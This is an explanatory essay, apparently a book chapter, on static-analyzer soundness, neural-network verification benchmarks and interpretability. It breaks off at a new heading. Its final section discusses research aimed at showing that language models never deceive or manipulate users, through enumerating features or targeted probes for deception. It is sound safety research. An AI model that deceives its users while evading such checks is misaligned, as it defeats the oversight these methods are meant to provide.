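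Reviewers can also easily overestimate how much code a tool has analysed. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran Semgrep, a tool that mainly matches patterns in source code, on files from 20,000 versions of C and C++ programs. Semgrep reported every run as successful, but its output also recorded parsing problems or timeouts in 79 per cent of cases, and in 113 cases it had scanned no files. A sound analyser must not skip code silently, and Astrée rejects what it doesn't support, but a reviewer using an unsound tool has to check the logs for skipped code.

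A short program in *Varieties of Static Analyzers*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, shows how much a proof can depend on its assumptions about numbers. The program searches a sorted array by repeatedly halving the part that could contain the value. To find the middle, it adds the lowest and highest remaining positions and divides by two, using 16-bit variables that can't exceed 32,767. For an array of 100 items, Astrée proves that no runtime error can occur. With 30,000 items, the search may continue in the upper half, from position 15,000 to 29,999. Those positions add up to 44,999, which is too large for the variable, so Astrée raises an alarm. A proof tool that treats the variables as ordinary whole numbers could certify both versions.

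A sound tool's guarantee depends on a list of assumptions that a reviewer can check one by one. The tool can check some of them itself. For example, the C standard often lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression. Astrée assumes that the compiler evaluates them from left to right, but it also raises an alarm wherever the order might matter. If there are no such alarms, the reviewer doesn't need to check this assumption. Nobody can write a complete list of assumptions for a tool that also skips whatever is too slow or too complicated to analyse.

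There is often little evidence of how well a tool works. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 analyzers that look for security problems, counted 182 papers that showed a tool could detect vulnerabilities but gave no detection statistics beyond the number found. Only 39 measured recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that a tool finds. One likely reason is that researchers rarely have a complete list of the bugs in their test programs.

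Finally, a list of errors may be short because people removed entries from it. Cousot and colleagues mention a company that analysed the web server Apache Tomcat and had staff remove the false alarms before customers saw the report. The customers depended on the staff's judgement as well as on the tool. A sound tool's proof holds only if every dismissal is correct, so each one needs a recorded reason.

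### The dispute over soundness

Like Kästner and colleagues, Cousot and colleagues object that it proves nothing when an unsound tool reports no errors, and they describe the shortcuts that make such tools miss bugs. One is to skip a difficult instruction. Suppose a program writes 42 through a pointer, and the analyzer has determined only that the pointer leads to one of 1,000 variables. A sound analyzer must assume that any of them may now be 42. If it had established that 900 of them were between 0 and 1, it loses all 900 facts, and many false alarms may follow. An unsound analyzer can ignore the write and keep the 900 facts, although one of them may now be wrong.

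Some tools follow each loop for only a limited number of iterations, so they can't find an overflow caused by rounding errors that build up over hours. Others find all the potential errors of some kind but report only the ones that seem most likely to be real.

Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, see unsound shortcuts as normal engineering. They knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that was built without some deliberate ones. A typical tool handles most of the language soundly but ignores a few features that are very hard to analyse, and they call such a tool "soundy".

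JavaScript's eval, one of these features, runs a piece of text as code. If the analyzer can't determine the text, a sound analysis has to assume that the code could do anything, which makes the rest of the results nearly useless. Analyzers therefore commonly treat eval as if it did nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance. Reflection lets Java programs choose code by name while they run. Livshits and colleagues warn that an analysis of Eclipse, a large programming environment, will probably leave out most of the program if it ignores reflection.

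Livshits and colleagues don't think this excuses researchers from saying what their tools ignore. Papers often mention these omissions only in passing, and readers may wrongly conclude that the analysis is sound. They want researchers to name the ignored features in each paper and measure how much those features matter in the programs tested, for example by comparing the analysis with what the programs do when run. Calling an analysis "sound except for eval" means little when nearly every large JavaScript program uses eval.

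The claim that no sound tool exists for industrial programs in a mainstream language seems too strong. Astrée is sound, under its stated assumptions, for Airbus's flight-control programs, which are industrial and written in C. But Astrée's designers achieved this by leaving out parts of C, so the claim is much more plausible for programs that use the whole language.

The two groups mostly have different uses in mind. Livshits and colleagues argue that general bug finders and security tools can tolerate unsoundness, while Cousot and colleagues want to know what follows when a tool finds nothing. For that purpose, it matters whether a tool rejects a feature or ignores it. An engineer whose program Astrée rejects knows that there is no proof, but a programmer whose tool ignores eval gets a clean report and may never learn that eval was skipped.

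### NIST's test of sound analyzers

A tool's developers may call it sound and be wrong. NIST has checked such claims as part of its Static Analysis Tool Exposition, or SATE, a recurring exercise for toolmakers. It named the criteria after the philosopher William of Ockham. To satisfy them, a tool had to meet three conditions:

1. Its developers claim that it is sound, or that it has a sound mode.
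2. For at least one kind of bug and one test case, it gives a definite answer for at least 75 per cent of the places where the bug could occur.
3. None of its definite answers is wrong.

The second condition excludes a tool that avoids mistakes by never giving a definite answer. NIST's *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* had set the threshold at 60 per cent for the previous round, in which Frama-C was the only participant.

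For the round published in 2020, NIST used the Juliet test suite, a collection of small artificial programs that the US National Security Agency developed. Each test has one function with a deliberate bug and at least one corrected version. If a sound tool raises no alarm at some place, that counts as a definite answer that the place is safe. To check the third condition, Black and Walia therefore had to confirm that the tool raised an alarm at every known bug. Astrée raised alarms at all 18,954 bugs they considered, and Frama-C at all 18,826.

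The first comparison for each kind of bug nearly always produced thousands of mismatches, and before NIST could reach these totals, it had to find out whether the tool, the list of bugs or a difference in definitions was responsible. The list was often wrong. For example, it lacked 576 overflows in code that multiplies a number by the size of an integer to calculate how much memory to request. Frama-C also stopped in 38 supposedly correct functions because they used a procedure meant for a different type of integer. According to NIST, Frama-C's reports had exposed flaws in 416 test cases in the previous round.

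At first, though, Astrée missed 54 reads beyond the end of an array. A string in C ends with a zero byte, and the programs with these errors print a string that lacks one, so printing continues into the memory that follows. The initial setup modelled the print function as doing nothing, so Astrée had no read to check. After NIST replaced the model, Astrée found all 54. AbsInt had supplied the original models and had warned that users should always check them against their own libraries.

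This was a mistake in an assumption, so it doesn't show that Astrée's reasoning is unsound. But NIST noticed the mistake only because it had a list of the bugs. An engineer analysing a new program has no such list and would have seen no alarm.

NIST also left out some tests. Black and Walia excluded all the C++ programs because Astrée did not yet support C++, and they excluded code that depends on how the machine lays out data in memory because neither tool checks for this. For Frama-C, they also skipped tests of gets, a notoriously dangerous input function, because the tool's library lacked a proper description of it.

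The exercise was weakest on the second condition. To save work, NIST did not count the places where each bug could occur, so it couldn't calculate the percentage. Black and Walia believed that both tools would pass because they had produced thousands of warnings. This is a poor argument, since a useless tool that raised an alarm on every line would produce even more. Astrée's results at Airbus are much better evidence that it isn't such a tool.

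Frama-C's *SATE VI Workshop* (2019) mentions at least four participants in this part of SATE. Some details of the others' results were still under discussion at the time. Black and Walia's report gives results only for Astrée and Frama-C.

### Finding mistakes in the analyzers

A test suite like Juliet covers only the bugs its makers thought of, so researchers have also tried to prove that analyzers are sound. *Checkification* (2025), a paper on testing analyzers, lists pen-and-paper proofs for Astrée. It also describes an analyzer whose developers proved it sound with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated parts of the analyzer from the definitions in the proof. This gives a stronger guarantee than a pen-and-paper proof, which can be correct about the design even if the code contains a mistake.

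In differential testing, researchers run several analyzers on the same program and look for disagreements. If one analyzer reports that the program is safe and another reports an error in it, at least one of them must be wrong. This method requires neither a proof nor a list of known bugs, and researchers can generate the test programs automatically by making many variants of existing ones.

*Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) reports a test of six mature analyzers on tens of thousands of programs. The test found soundness or precision problems in four of them. It detects mistakes by looking for disagreements between analyzers, so it can't find a mistake they all share. The results are still a good reason to ask how a tool was tested, even if its developers have published a proof.

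### Measuring how many bugs a tool misses

Unsound tools miss bugs. To estimate how many, researchers usually run the tools on code that still contains known bugs and count how many of those bugs the tools report.

In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) ran five free analyzers on seven open-source programs, including OpenSSL, with 112 known security bugs among them. The analyzers were CodeQL, Infer, Semgrep, Clang Static Analyzer and Flawfinder, which flags calls to procedures that programmers often misuse. With all relevant security checks turned on, the tools produced a total of about 44,000 reports.

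With so many reports, it is hard to tell which bugs a tool has found. Hassler and colleagues first counted a bug as found if a tool had reported a similar type of bug in the same function. By this measure, the tools found 40 of the 112 bugs. Two researchers then read all 424 reports in the affected functions and judged whether each would have led a code reviewer to the known bug. They decided that only 35 would have, and these covered 12 bugs. CodeQL found eight, Flawfinder five, Clang Static Analyzer three, and Infer and Semgrep two each, with some overlap. Together, the five tools missed 100 of the 112 bugs, or 89 per cent, and the automatic count was more than three times the manual one.

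Lipp also led an earlier 2022 study in which analyzers missed most of the memory vulnerabilities in a benchmark. Hassler and colleagues took their automatic matching from that study. If the matching was as generous there, the analyzers missed even more vulnerabilities than the study reported.

Hassler and colleagues also tested 13 fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. The fuzzers found 43 of the bugs, and the fuzzers and analyzers together found at most 55, fewer than half. Every fuzzer missed an overflow in the programming language PHP that occurs only on 32-bit machines, because the researchers ran the fuzzers on 64-bit machines. An analyzer can in principle check for errors on both kinds of machine without running the program.

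Tools that miss most bugs can still raise many false alarms. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) reports on a sample of warnings that CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck raised about the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the media library Libav. Researchers checked 364 warnings by hand, which took around 100 hours, and judged only 45 of them, or 12 per cent, to be real bugs.

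Tang and colleagues used a much larger sample, with 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They counted a version as flagged if the tool reported anything relevant in the files that the repair changed. A tool that detects the vulnerabilities should flag the vulnerable versions much more often than the repaired ones.

| Tool and year of release | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
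|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Over five years, the number of vulnerable versions CodeQL flagged almost tripled, but so did the number of repaired versions it flagged, so it got no better at telling the two apart. Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable versions clearly more often than repaired ones, and the 2026 release lost this advantage. Tang and colleagues caution that their setup changed along with each release, so the figures don't isolate the effect of upgrading a tool.

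A case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, shows how a tool can get credit for a bug it hasn't found. The 2024 release of CodeQL warned about a possible overflow in the vulnerable version, which counted as a success. But the fix addressed a different problem, an empty field in a web request, and the warning still appeared afterwards, seven lines further down.

These percentages are not false-alarm rates, because a repaired file may contain other real bugs. The scoring is also crude, since a tool that raises an unrelated alarm in both versions gets no credit even if it also finds the vulnerability. But the results agree with those of Hassler and colleagues on the main point, that a study can make a tool look far better than it is by counting a bug as found whenever the tool reports something nearby.

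NIST's perfect scores don't contradict this. Black and Walia spent days adjusting the settings with the toolmakers' help, the programs were tiny, and false alarms did not count against a tool. Hassler and colleagues tested different tools on large real programs. Together, the two studies don't show that Astrée would find all 112 bugs in Hassler's study without too much setup work or too many false alarms.

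### Why known bugs are a biased sample

The percentage of known bugs that a tool detects may differ greatly from the percentage it detects of all bugs. Suppose programmers introduce 100 bugs, an analyzer finds 60 during code review, and the programmers fix those before release. The other 40 reach users, and some of them end up in a public database. A researcher who later tests the same analyzer on the database will find that it detects none of them, although it caught 60 per cent of the original 100.

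This bias makes analyzers look worse, and it may have affected Hassler and colleagues' results. OpenSSL's developers had fixed problems that Infer reported in 2014, so those bugs could not turn up in later vulnerability records. But Hassler and colleagues suspect that most of the projects didn't use such analyzers regularly, because the tools still reported so many problems.

The bias can also favor the tool. People find bugs with the methods they have, so a database contains many bugs that those methods find easily and few that nobody knows how to look for. A tool that works in a similar way will do well on it. Facebook's count of known misses for Zoncolan has the same limitation. Hassler and colleagues say that no benchmark of real bugs can correct for this, because nobody can know what the undiscovered bugs are like.

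Language models that search code for bugs, rather than judge an analyzer's alarms, are even harder to assess this way, because a model may have read about a published bug and its fix during training. A fairer test would use new bugs and have the project's maintainers decide which reports are correct. That would measure how many of the model's reports are false, but not how many bugs it missed. A model also has no equivalent of Astrée's rules, which cover every possible run, so a program may still contain any kind of error even if the model finds none.

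## Proving narrow properties of neural networks

A neural network is a program, and in some ways a simpler one than flight-control software. It usually runs only additions, multiplications and a few nonlinear functions, in a fixed order. It has no pointers and often no loops. A sound analyzer can therefore carry a range of inputs through a network, much as Astrée carries ranges through C code, and prove statements about every input in the range.

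A neural network does most of its calculation in neurons, which multiply each input by a fixed number called a weight, add up the results and apply a nonlinear function. This function is often the ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Such calculations seldom cause runtime errors, so researchers check properties of the network's answers instead. The most common is robustness, which means that the answer stays the same when a given input changes within a stated limit. For example, a picture of a cat should keep its label as long as no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range.

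### Two neurons that cancel out

Consider a tiny network that computes

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) − x

for x between −1 and 1. If x is positive, this is x − 0 − x = 0. If x is negative, it is 0 − (−x) − x = 0. The output is always 0, but an analyzer has to work that out.

With intervals, relu(x) and relu(−x) are each in [0, 1], and x is in [−1, 1]. The largest result these intervals allow is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and the smallest is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, so the analyzer computes [−2, 2]. As with n−n+1, the rules treat the occurrences of x as unrelated.

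A better method keeps the dependence on x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines:

0.5x ≤ relu(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−0.5x ≤ relu(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

For the upper bound on f, we take the upper line for relu(x) and the lower line for relu(−x), which gives (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5x − x = 0.5. The lower bound is 0.5x − (−0.5x + 0.5) − x = −0.5. The terms in x cancel, so f lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Bound propagation carries such bounds through a network layer by layer.

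The lower line for relu(x) could have any slope from 0 to 1. With a slope of 0, the lower bound on f drops to −1. Modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically. A bad slope makes the analysis less precise but keeps it sound, as a bad suggestion from Airbus engineers could with Astrée.

Many verifiers store these relations as a zonotope, which represents each quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, a zonotope passes through the linear steps of a network exactly, while each nonlinear step adds an error. If x is e₁, relu(x) becomes 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂ and relu(−x) becomes 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃, where the e₂ and e₃ terms are the errors. In f, the e₁ terms cancel and only 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃ remains, which again gives [−0.5, 0.5].

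The remaining error disappears if we split the problem at x = 0. Both ReLUs are linear on each side, so the analyzer computes exactly 0. Branch-and-bound automates this. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole input range and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it looks for an input that violates the property. If it finds none, it splits the problem, either by halving an input's range or by separating a neuron's positive and negative cases, and repeats the process on each part. The bound of 0.5 is enough to prove that f stays below 1, but the verifier has to split once to prove that f stays below 0.1.

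Verifying a network with 300 ReLUs could in principle require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. The general problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. But many neurons receive only positive or only negative values over the whole input range, so the verifier doesn't have to split on them. A good bound can also often settle a case before the verifier has split on every remaining neuron.

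### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

Researchers have long tested verifiers on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation and five outputs that score the possible advisories. Researchers first checked ten properties of these networks in 2017, which took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2018 a tool called AI2 applied abstract interpretation, the theory behind Astrée, to image classifiers.

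Verifiers now compete every year on shared tasks. Each task gives a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds, supply a counterexample, or return no verdict. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, each of which had a time limit of about two minutes.

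The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. PyRAT, a tool based on abstract interpretation, was third with 2,679.

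Another entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much branch-and-bound adds. It searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, but never splits a problem. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. Transformers are the kind of network used in current language models, but the ones in the table classify images.

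| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

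The largest network was among the easiest, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the input range also matters, and some of the VGG-16 tasks allow only one pixel to change. For the CIFAR-100 networks and the transformers, the people who set the tasks removed cases that a basic form of bound propagation could prove. For the transformers, they also removed cases in which an attack had found a counterexample. The shares can therefore be used to compare tools, but not to estimate how often a typical network is robust.

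Some developers make verification easier by training a network to have tight bounds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions a theoretical result that for any network there is a similar one that interval analysis can verify, but constructing it is likely to take exponential effort. Training is more practical but reduces accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 per pixel, classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

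### Proofs that nobody checked

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that a property holds is much harder to verify. The competition accepts such a claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. It deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

Under this rule, SobolBox received credit for 204 claims that a property holds, and full marks on two benchmarks, without proving anything. It samples inputs and searches for violations, and its developer describes such claims as unsound. Most of them are probably true, since other tools proved many of the same properties, but on one set of image generators SobolBox received credit for a claim that no other tool had proved.

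The vision transformer benchmark is a more important case. A tool called ACT received credit for all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This could be a real advance or an undetected mistake. The benchmark's makers removed the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools as a result. Ladner and colleagues don't explain ACT's result, and the tool received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

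Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and the other includes properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples. On the second, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one. But the published counts combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, so a penalty alone doesn't show that a tool is unsound. For instance, most of the 955 penalties for a tool called Agate may come from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

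Many verification methods also ignore rounding, so if a network's output comes extremely close to a limit, a proof may not hold for the network that actually runs. PyRAT's developers say their tool, like Astrée, accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker. This would be especially valuable for a verifier like Vibecheck, which received no penalties in 2026 but was written mostly by an AI system.

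### How far this reaches into transformers

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their makers simplified them to make verification feasible. Transformers are hard to verify partly because of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences another. Attention computes a score by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly.

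The smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, may be the largest language model with published results of this kind. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether statements about GPT-2's attention scores still hold after small changes to the model's input. It uses a form of zonotope that also keeps products of the unknowns. In the first layer, this method certified 85.4 per cent of 480 cases, compared with 8.5 per cent for interval analysis and 0.2 per cent for CROWN, the basic method behind α,β-CROWN. It also certified some cases in the second layer.

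The 85.4 per cent figure should be read with caution because the same paper reports that a search for violations found only 44.8 per cent of cases to be stable. A sound method can't certify a case with a known violation, so either the two figures measure different things or one of them is wrong. Even if the certificates are correct, they cover only attention in two of the model's twelve layers, not the text it produces.

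### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Robustness proofs cover small regions around particular inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to use an understanding of a model to prove something about its behaviour on all its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

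The experiment used 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and on average the models got 99.92 per cent of them right. The goal was to prove a lower bound on this accuracy.

The researchers found that the models attend more to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input contains 31 once and 30 three times, the 31 still receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53 per cent, of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

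Each proof pairs a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights with a mathematical argument that the bound can never exceed the true accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They tried 102 strategies, four of which appear here with their average results.

| Strategy | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy proved |
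|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

Each simplified input contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The model averages what it copies from each number, weighted by the attention each receives. In the input 12, 7, 50, 20, the 12 and the 7 together therefore can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would in both places. If the model is right about 12, 12, 50, 20 and 7, 7, 50, 20, it is also right about the original. The program also assumes the worst possible order, which weakens the proof only slightly because order has little effect on the model's output. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations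 than running the model on every input.

Numbers well below the largest receive very little attention. The program uses this to reduce computation further by assuming that the model copies whichever of them would do the most harm, instead of examining each one separately.

The averaging trick addresses the same problem as the ReLU example. Suppose one part of a calculation is y and another is −y plus a tiny amount, where y is either 0 or 10. The sum is always close to 0, but minimising each part separately gives 0 and about −10. The trick moves the average of the second part, which is about −y, into the first, so that the large terms cancel before the program minimises each part. This doubled the accuracy that the researchers could prove, with almost no extra computation.

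They also tried to simplify the table of attention scores for every pair of numbers. One pattern in this table, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. When they kept only that pattern and bounded the rest, they could still prove 67.5 per cent accuracy. Proofs that used such approximations tended to give better bounds for models whose attention fitted the pattern more closely.

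The models' real accuracy was the same under every strategy, so the gap between 99.9 and 70.2 per cent comes from what the shorter proof ignores or treats too pessimistically. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using the method to judge explanations, since a good explanation should yield a short, tight proof. This is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible. However, the result also depends on the proof writer's skill, because a correct explanation can still give a poor bound if nobody finds the right proof technique.

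With four numbers, it is feasible to run the model on every input and get a perfect answer. The shorter proofs would matter for larger problems. Ten numbers would give over a quintillion inputs, while the work for the 95 per cent proof would grow only with the square of the number of positions. Gross and colleagues tested the approach on another 604 models with different input lengths, but all of them performed the same simple task and lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that most transformers have.

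A later paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), analyzes such a layer. The networks it studies learn addition that wraps around, as on a clock where five hours after nine is two. Researchers had already described the overall algorithm, but not how the ReLU neurons did their part. The paper explains the layer as numerical integration, with each neuron adding one small piece to a sum that approximates an integral, and supports this explanation with a formal proof.

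*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to improve explanations of neural networks. Researchers often try to identify a circuit, a small part of a network responsible for some behaviour, and usually test it on a sample of inputs. For image classifiers, this paper's algorithms find circuits that provably agree with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs. This agreement doesn't prove that the network behaves correctly in that region.

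### Why errors grow with depth

Suppose each neuron in a layer adds up 1,000 inputs with weights of about 0.03, some positive and some negative, and each input may be off by 0.01. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the sum is also off by about 0.01. A sound interval analysis has to allow for the worst case, in which every error pushes the sum in the same direction, so its bound is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.3. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but the guaranteed bound is 270.

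Methods that keep linear relations avoid this loss in the linear steps, but they still have to allow for the worst combination of errors from the nonlinear steps. Splitting cases removes only some of these errors.

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in a single layer, where the attention scores are a product of several matrices. Approximating the whole product introduced only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel. As one alternative, they suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which might work for much larger models but would give up the guarantee that makes a sound analysis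 valuable.

### Writing the property down

A verifier also needs an exact condition on the inputs and another on the outputs. These are fairly easy to write for ACAS Xu, because its five inputs are physical quantities. No formula picks out every possible picture of a stop sign, so researchers check small changes to particular pictures. The resulting proofs cover only those pictures and the small changes to them.

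The mathematical condition can also differ from what its author intended. One benchmark concerns cameras that move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Its condition lets each pixel vary independently within the range of values it takes during the movement. The condition therefore includes images that no camera position would produce, and a violation may involve one of them.

The sentence classifiers show how much harder this is for language. One has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark combines each question with generated rewordings, uses a language model to turn every version into a list of numbers, and draws the smallest box around the results. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But the box can contain points that match no sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may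 lie outside it. A proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

Another approach is to put a second network in front of the one being tested. In one benchmark, this second network, a generator, turns a chosen distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and the verifier checks whether the tested network estimates the distance correctly. This lets engineers state a property about vehicles rather than pixels, but the proof applies to real traffic only if the generated pictures resemble what a camera would record. Airbus engineers relied on a similar assumption when they replaced library procedures with models.

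The competition's new format for stating properties can also express relations between several runs or several networks, such as the requirement that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Each property must still be written as a formula, and nobody has a formula for a property such as deception.

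## Looking for one property inside a language model

Nobody has proved that a large language model never deceives its users, and the verifiers that work on small image classifiers are far from able to handle the text a language model writes. Researchers instead look inside the model for signs of what it is doing. They disagree about how much of the model they need to understand first.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers try to describe activations in terms of features, which are properties of the text that the model represents, such as whether it is in French or mentions a dog.

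### Listing every feature

In 2022 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Toy Models of Superposition* in its interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought the most promising route was to list all of the model's features, an approach known as enumerative safety. With a complete list, they could make statements about every feature, and might be able to say that certain kinds of circuit don't exist anywhere in the model. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

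The researchers expected even a safe model to have features for deception, because a model that represents the world has to represent lying. A claim that a model is safe would have to be narrower, for instance that no deception feature plays any part in the circuits that determine the model's answers.

Listing a model's features is hard because a model can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activations are points on a plane, and the model needs to store three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. When only the first feature is active, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, which gives the correct result. If two features are active at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement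 works well only if features rarely occur together. Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature, so nobody can list the features by listing the neurons.

Superposition also made Anthropic's toy networks more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. An attacker could disturb an important feature by slightly activating several minor ones.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) gave "a model will never lie" as an example of what he hoped to establish. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it would require solving superposition and finding a way to analyse very large models. In the published debate *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that the procedure is "very poorly specified". This seems right, because there is no agreed test of whether a list of a model's features is complete.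 Astrée's designers could list every operation in C that can fail, since the language has a fixed set of them.

The main attempts to make such a list use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry is one feature. The sum still differs significantly from the real activation, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports no sign of this error going away. This is a serious problem for a claim about all features, because the part the autoencoder leaves out could contain anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists instability among the known problems, meaning that the features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

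Even a good list of features would not show how they interact. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish between explaining why a model gave one particular answer and reasoning about the model more broadly. They see superposition in the weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single answers to reasoning about the whole model. Supporting a claim that a model never lies requires that broader reasoning.

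### The argument for checking one property

Targeted interpretability means examining a model's internals for one chosen property without explaining the rest. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Many decisions about a model depend on one property, such as whether it is deceiving the user in this conversation.
2. People can check one property of a complicated system without understanding everything else about it.
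3. A model's activations contain enough information to reveal the property.
4. Nobody will fully explain the most capable models in time for these decisions.
5. Researchers should therefore look for particular properties now instead of waiting for a complete explanation.

Static analysis is good evidence that people can check one property of a system separately from the rest. Astrée needed no description of how to fly an aircraft to prove that no runtime error could occur in the A340's flight-control software. But we can't learn from software how soon anyone will fully explain a large language model, or whether a model's activations reveal deception, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

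In *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Somani (2026) explicitly compares language models with software. Nobody can prove that the Chrome browser will never crash, he writes, but people can prove that specific routines in it are memory-safe. He wants similar guarantees for language models, such as a proof that a certain circuit can't activate a forbidden feature on any input from a precisely defined set. He thinks no foreseeable technique could prove that a model never produces harmful output.

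Another essay, *Verification and Transparency*, explains how the two approaches can help each other. Verification tries to prove or disprove one stated property. Transparency gives people something, such as a program's source code, that makes many properties easier to check.

Some comparisons with software support the search for full understanding instead. According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a programmer who reverse engineers a program can somehow understand its behaviour over an enormous range of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, says in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that it aims to combine interpretability with formal verification. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network itself and as incomprehensible to people,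 because an algorithm would read it.

Somani and ARC both envision proofs or something close to them. But most targeted methods in use today offer no guarantee, so they are more like Coverity than Astrée.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

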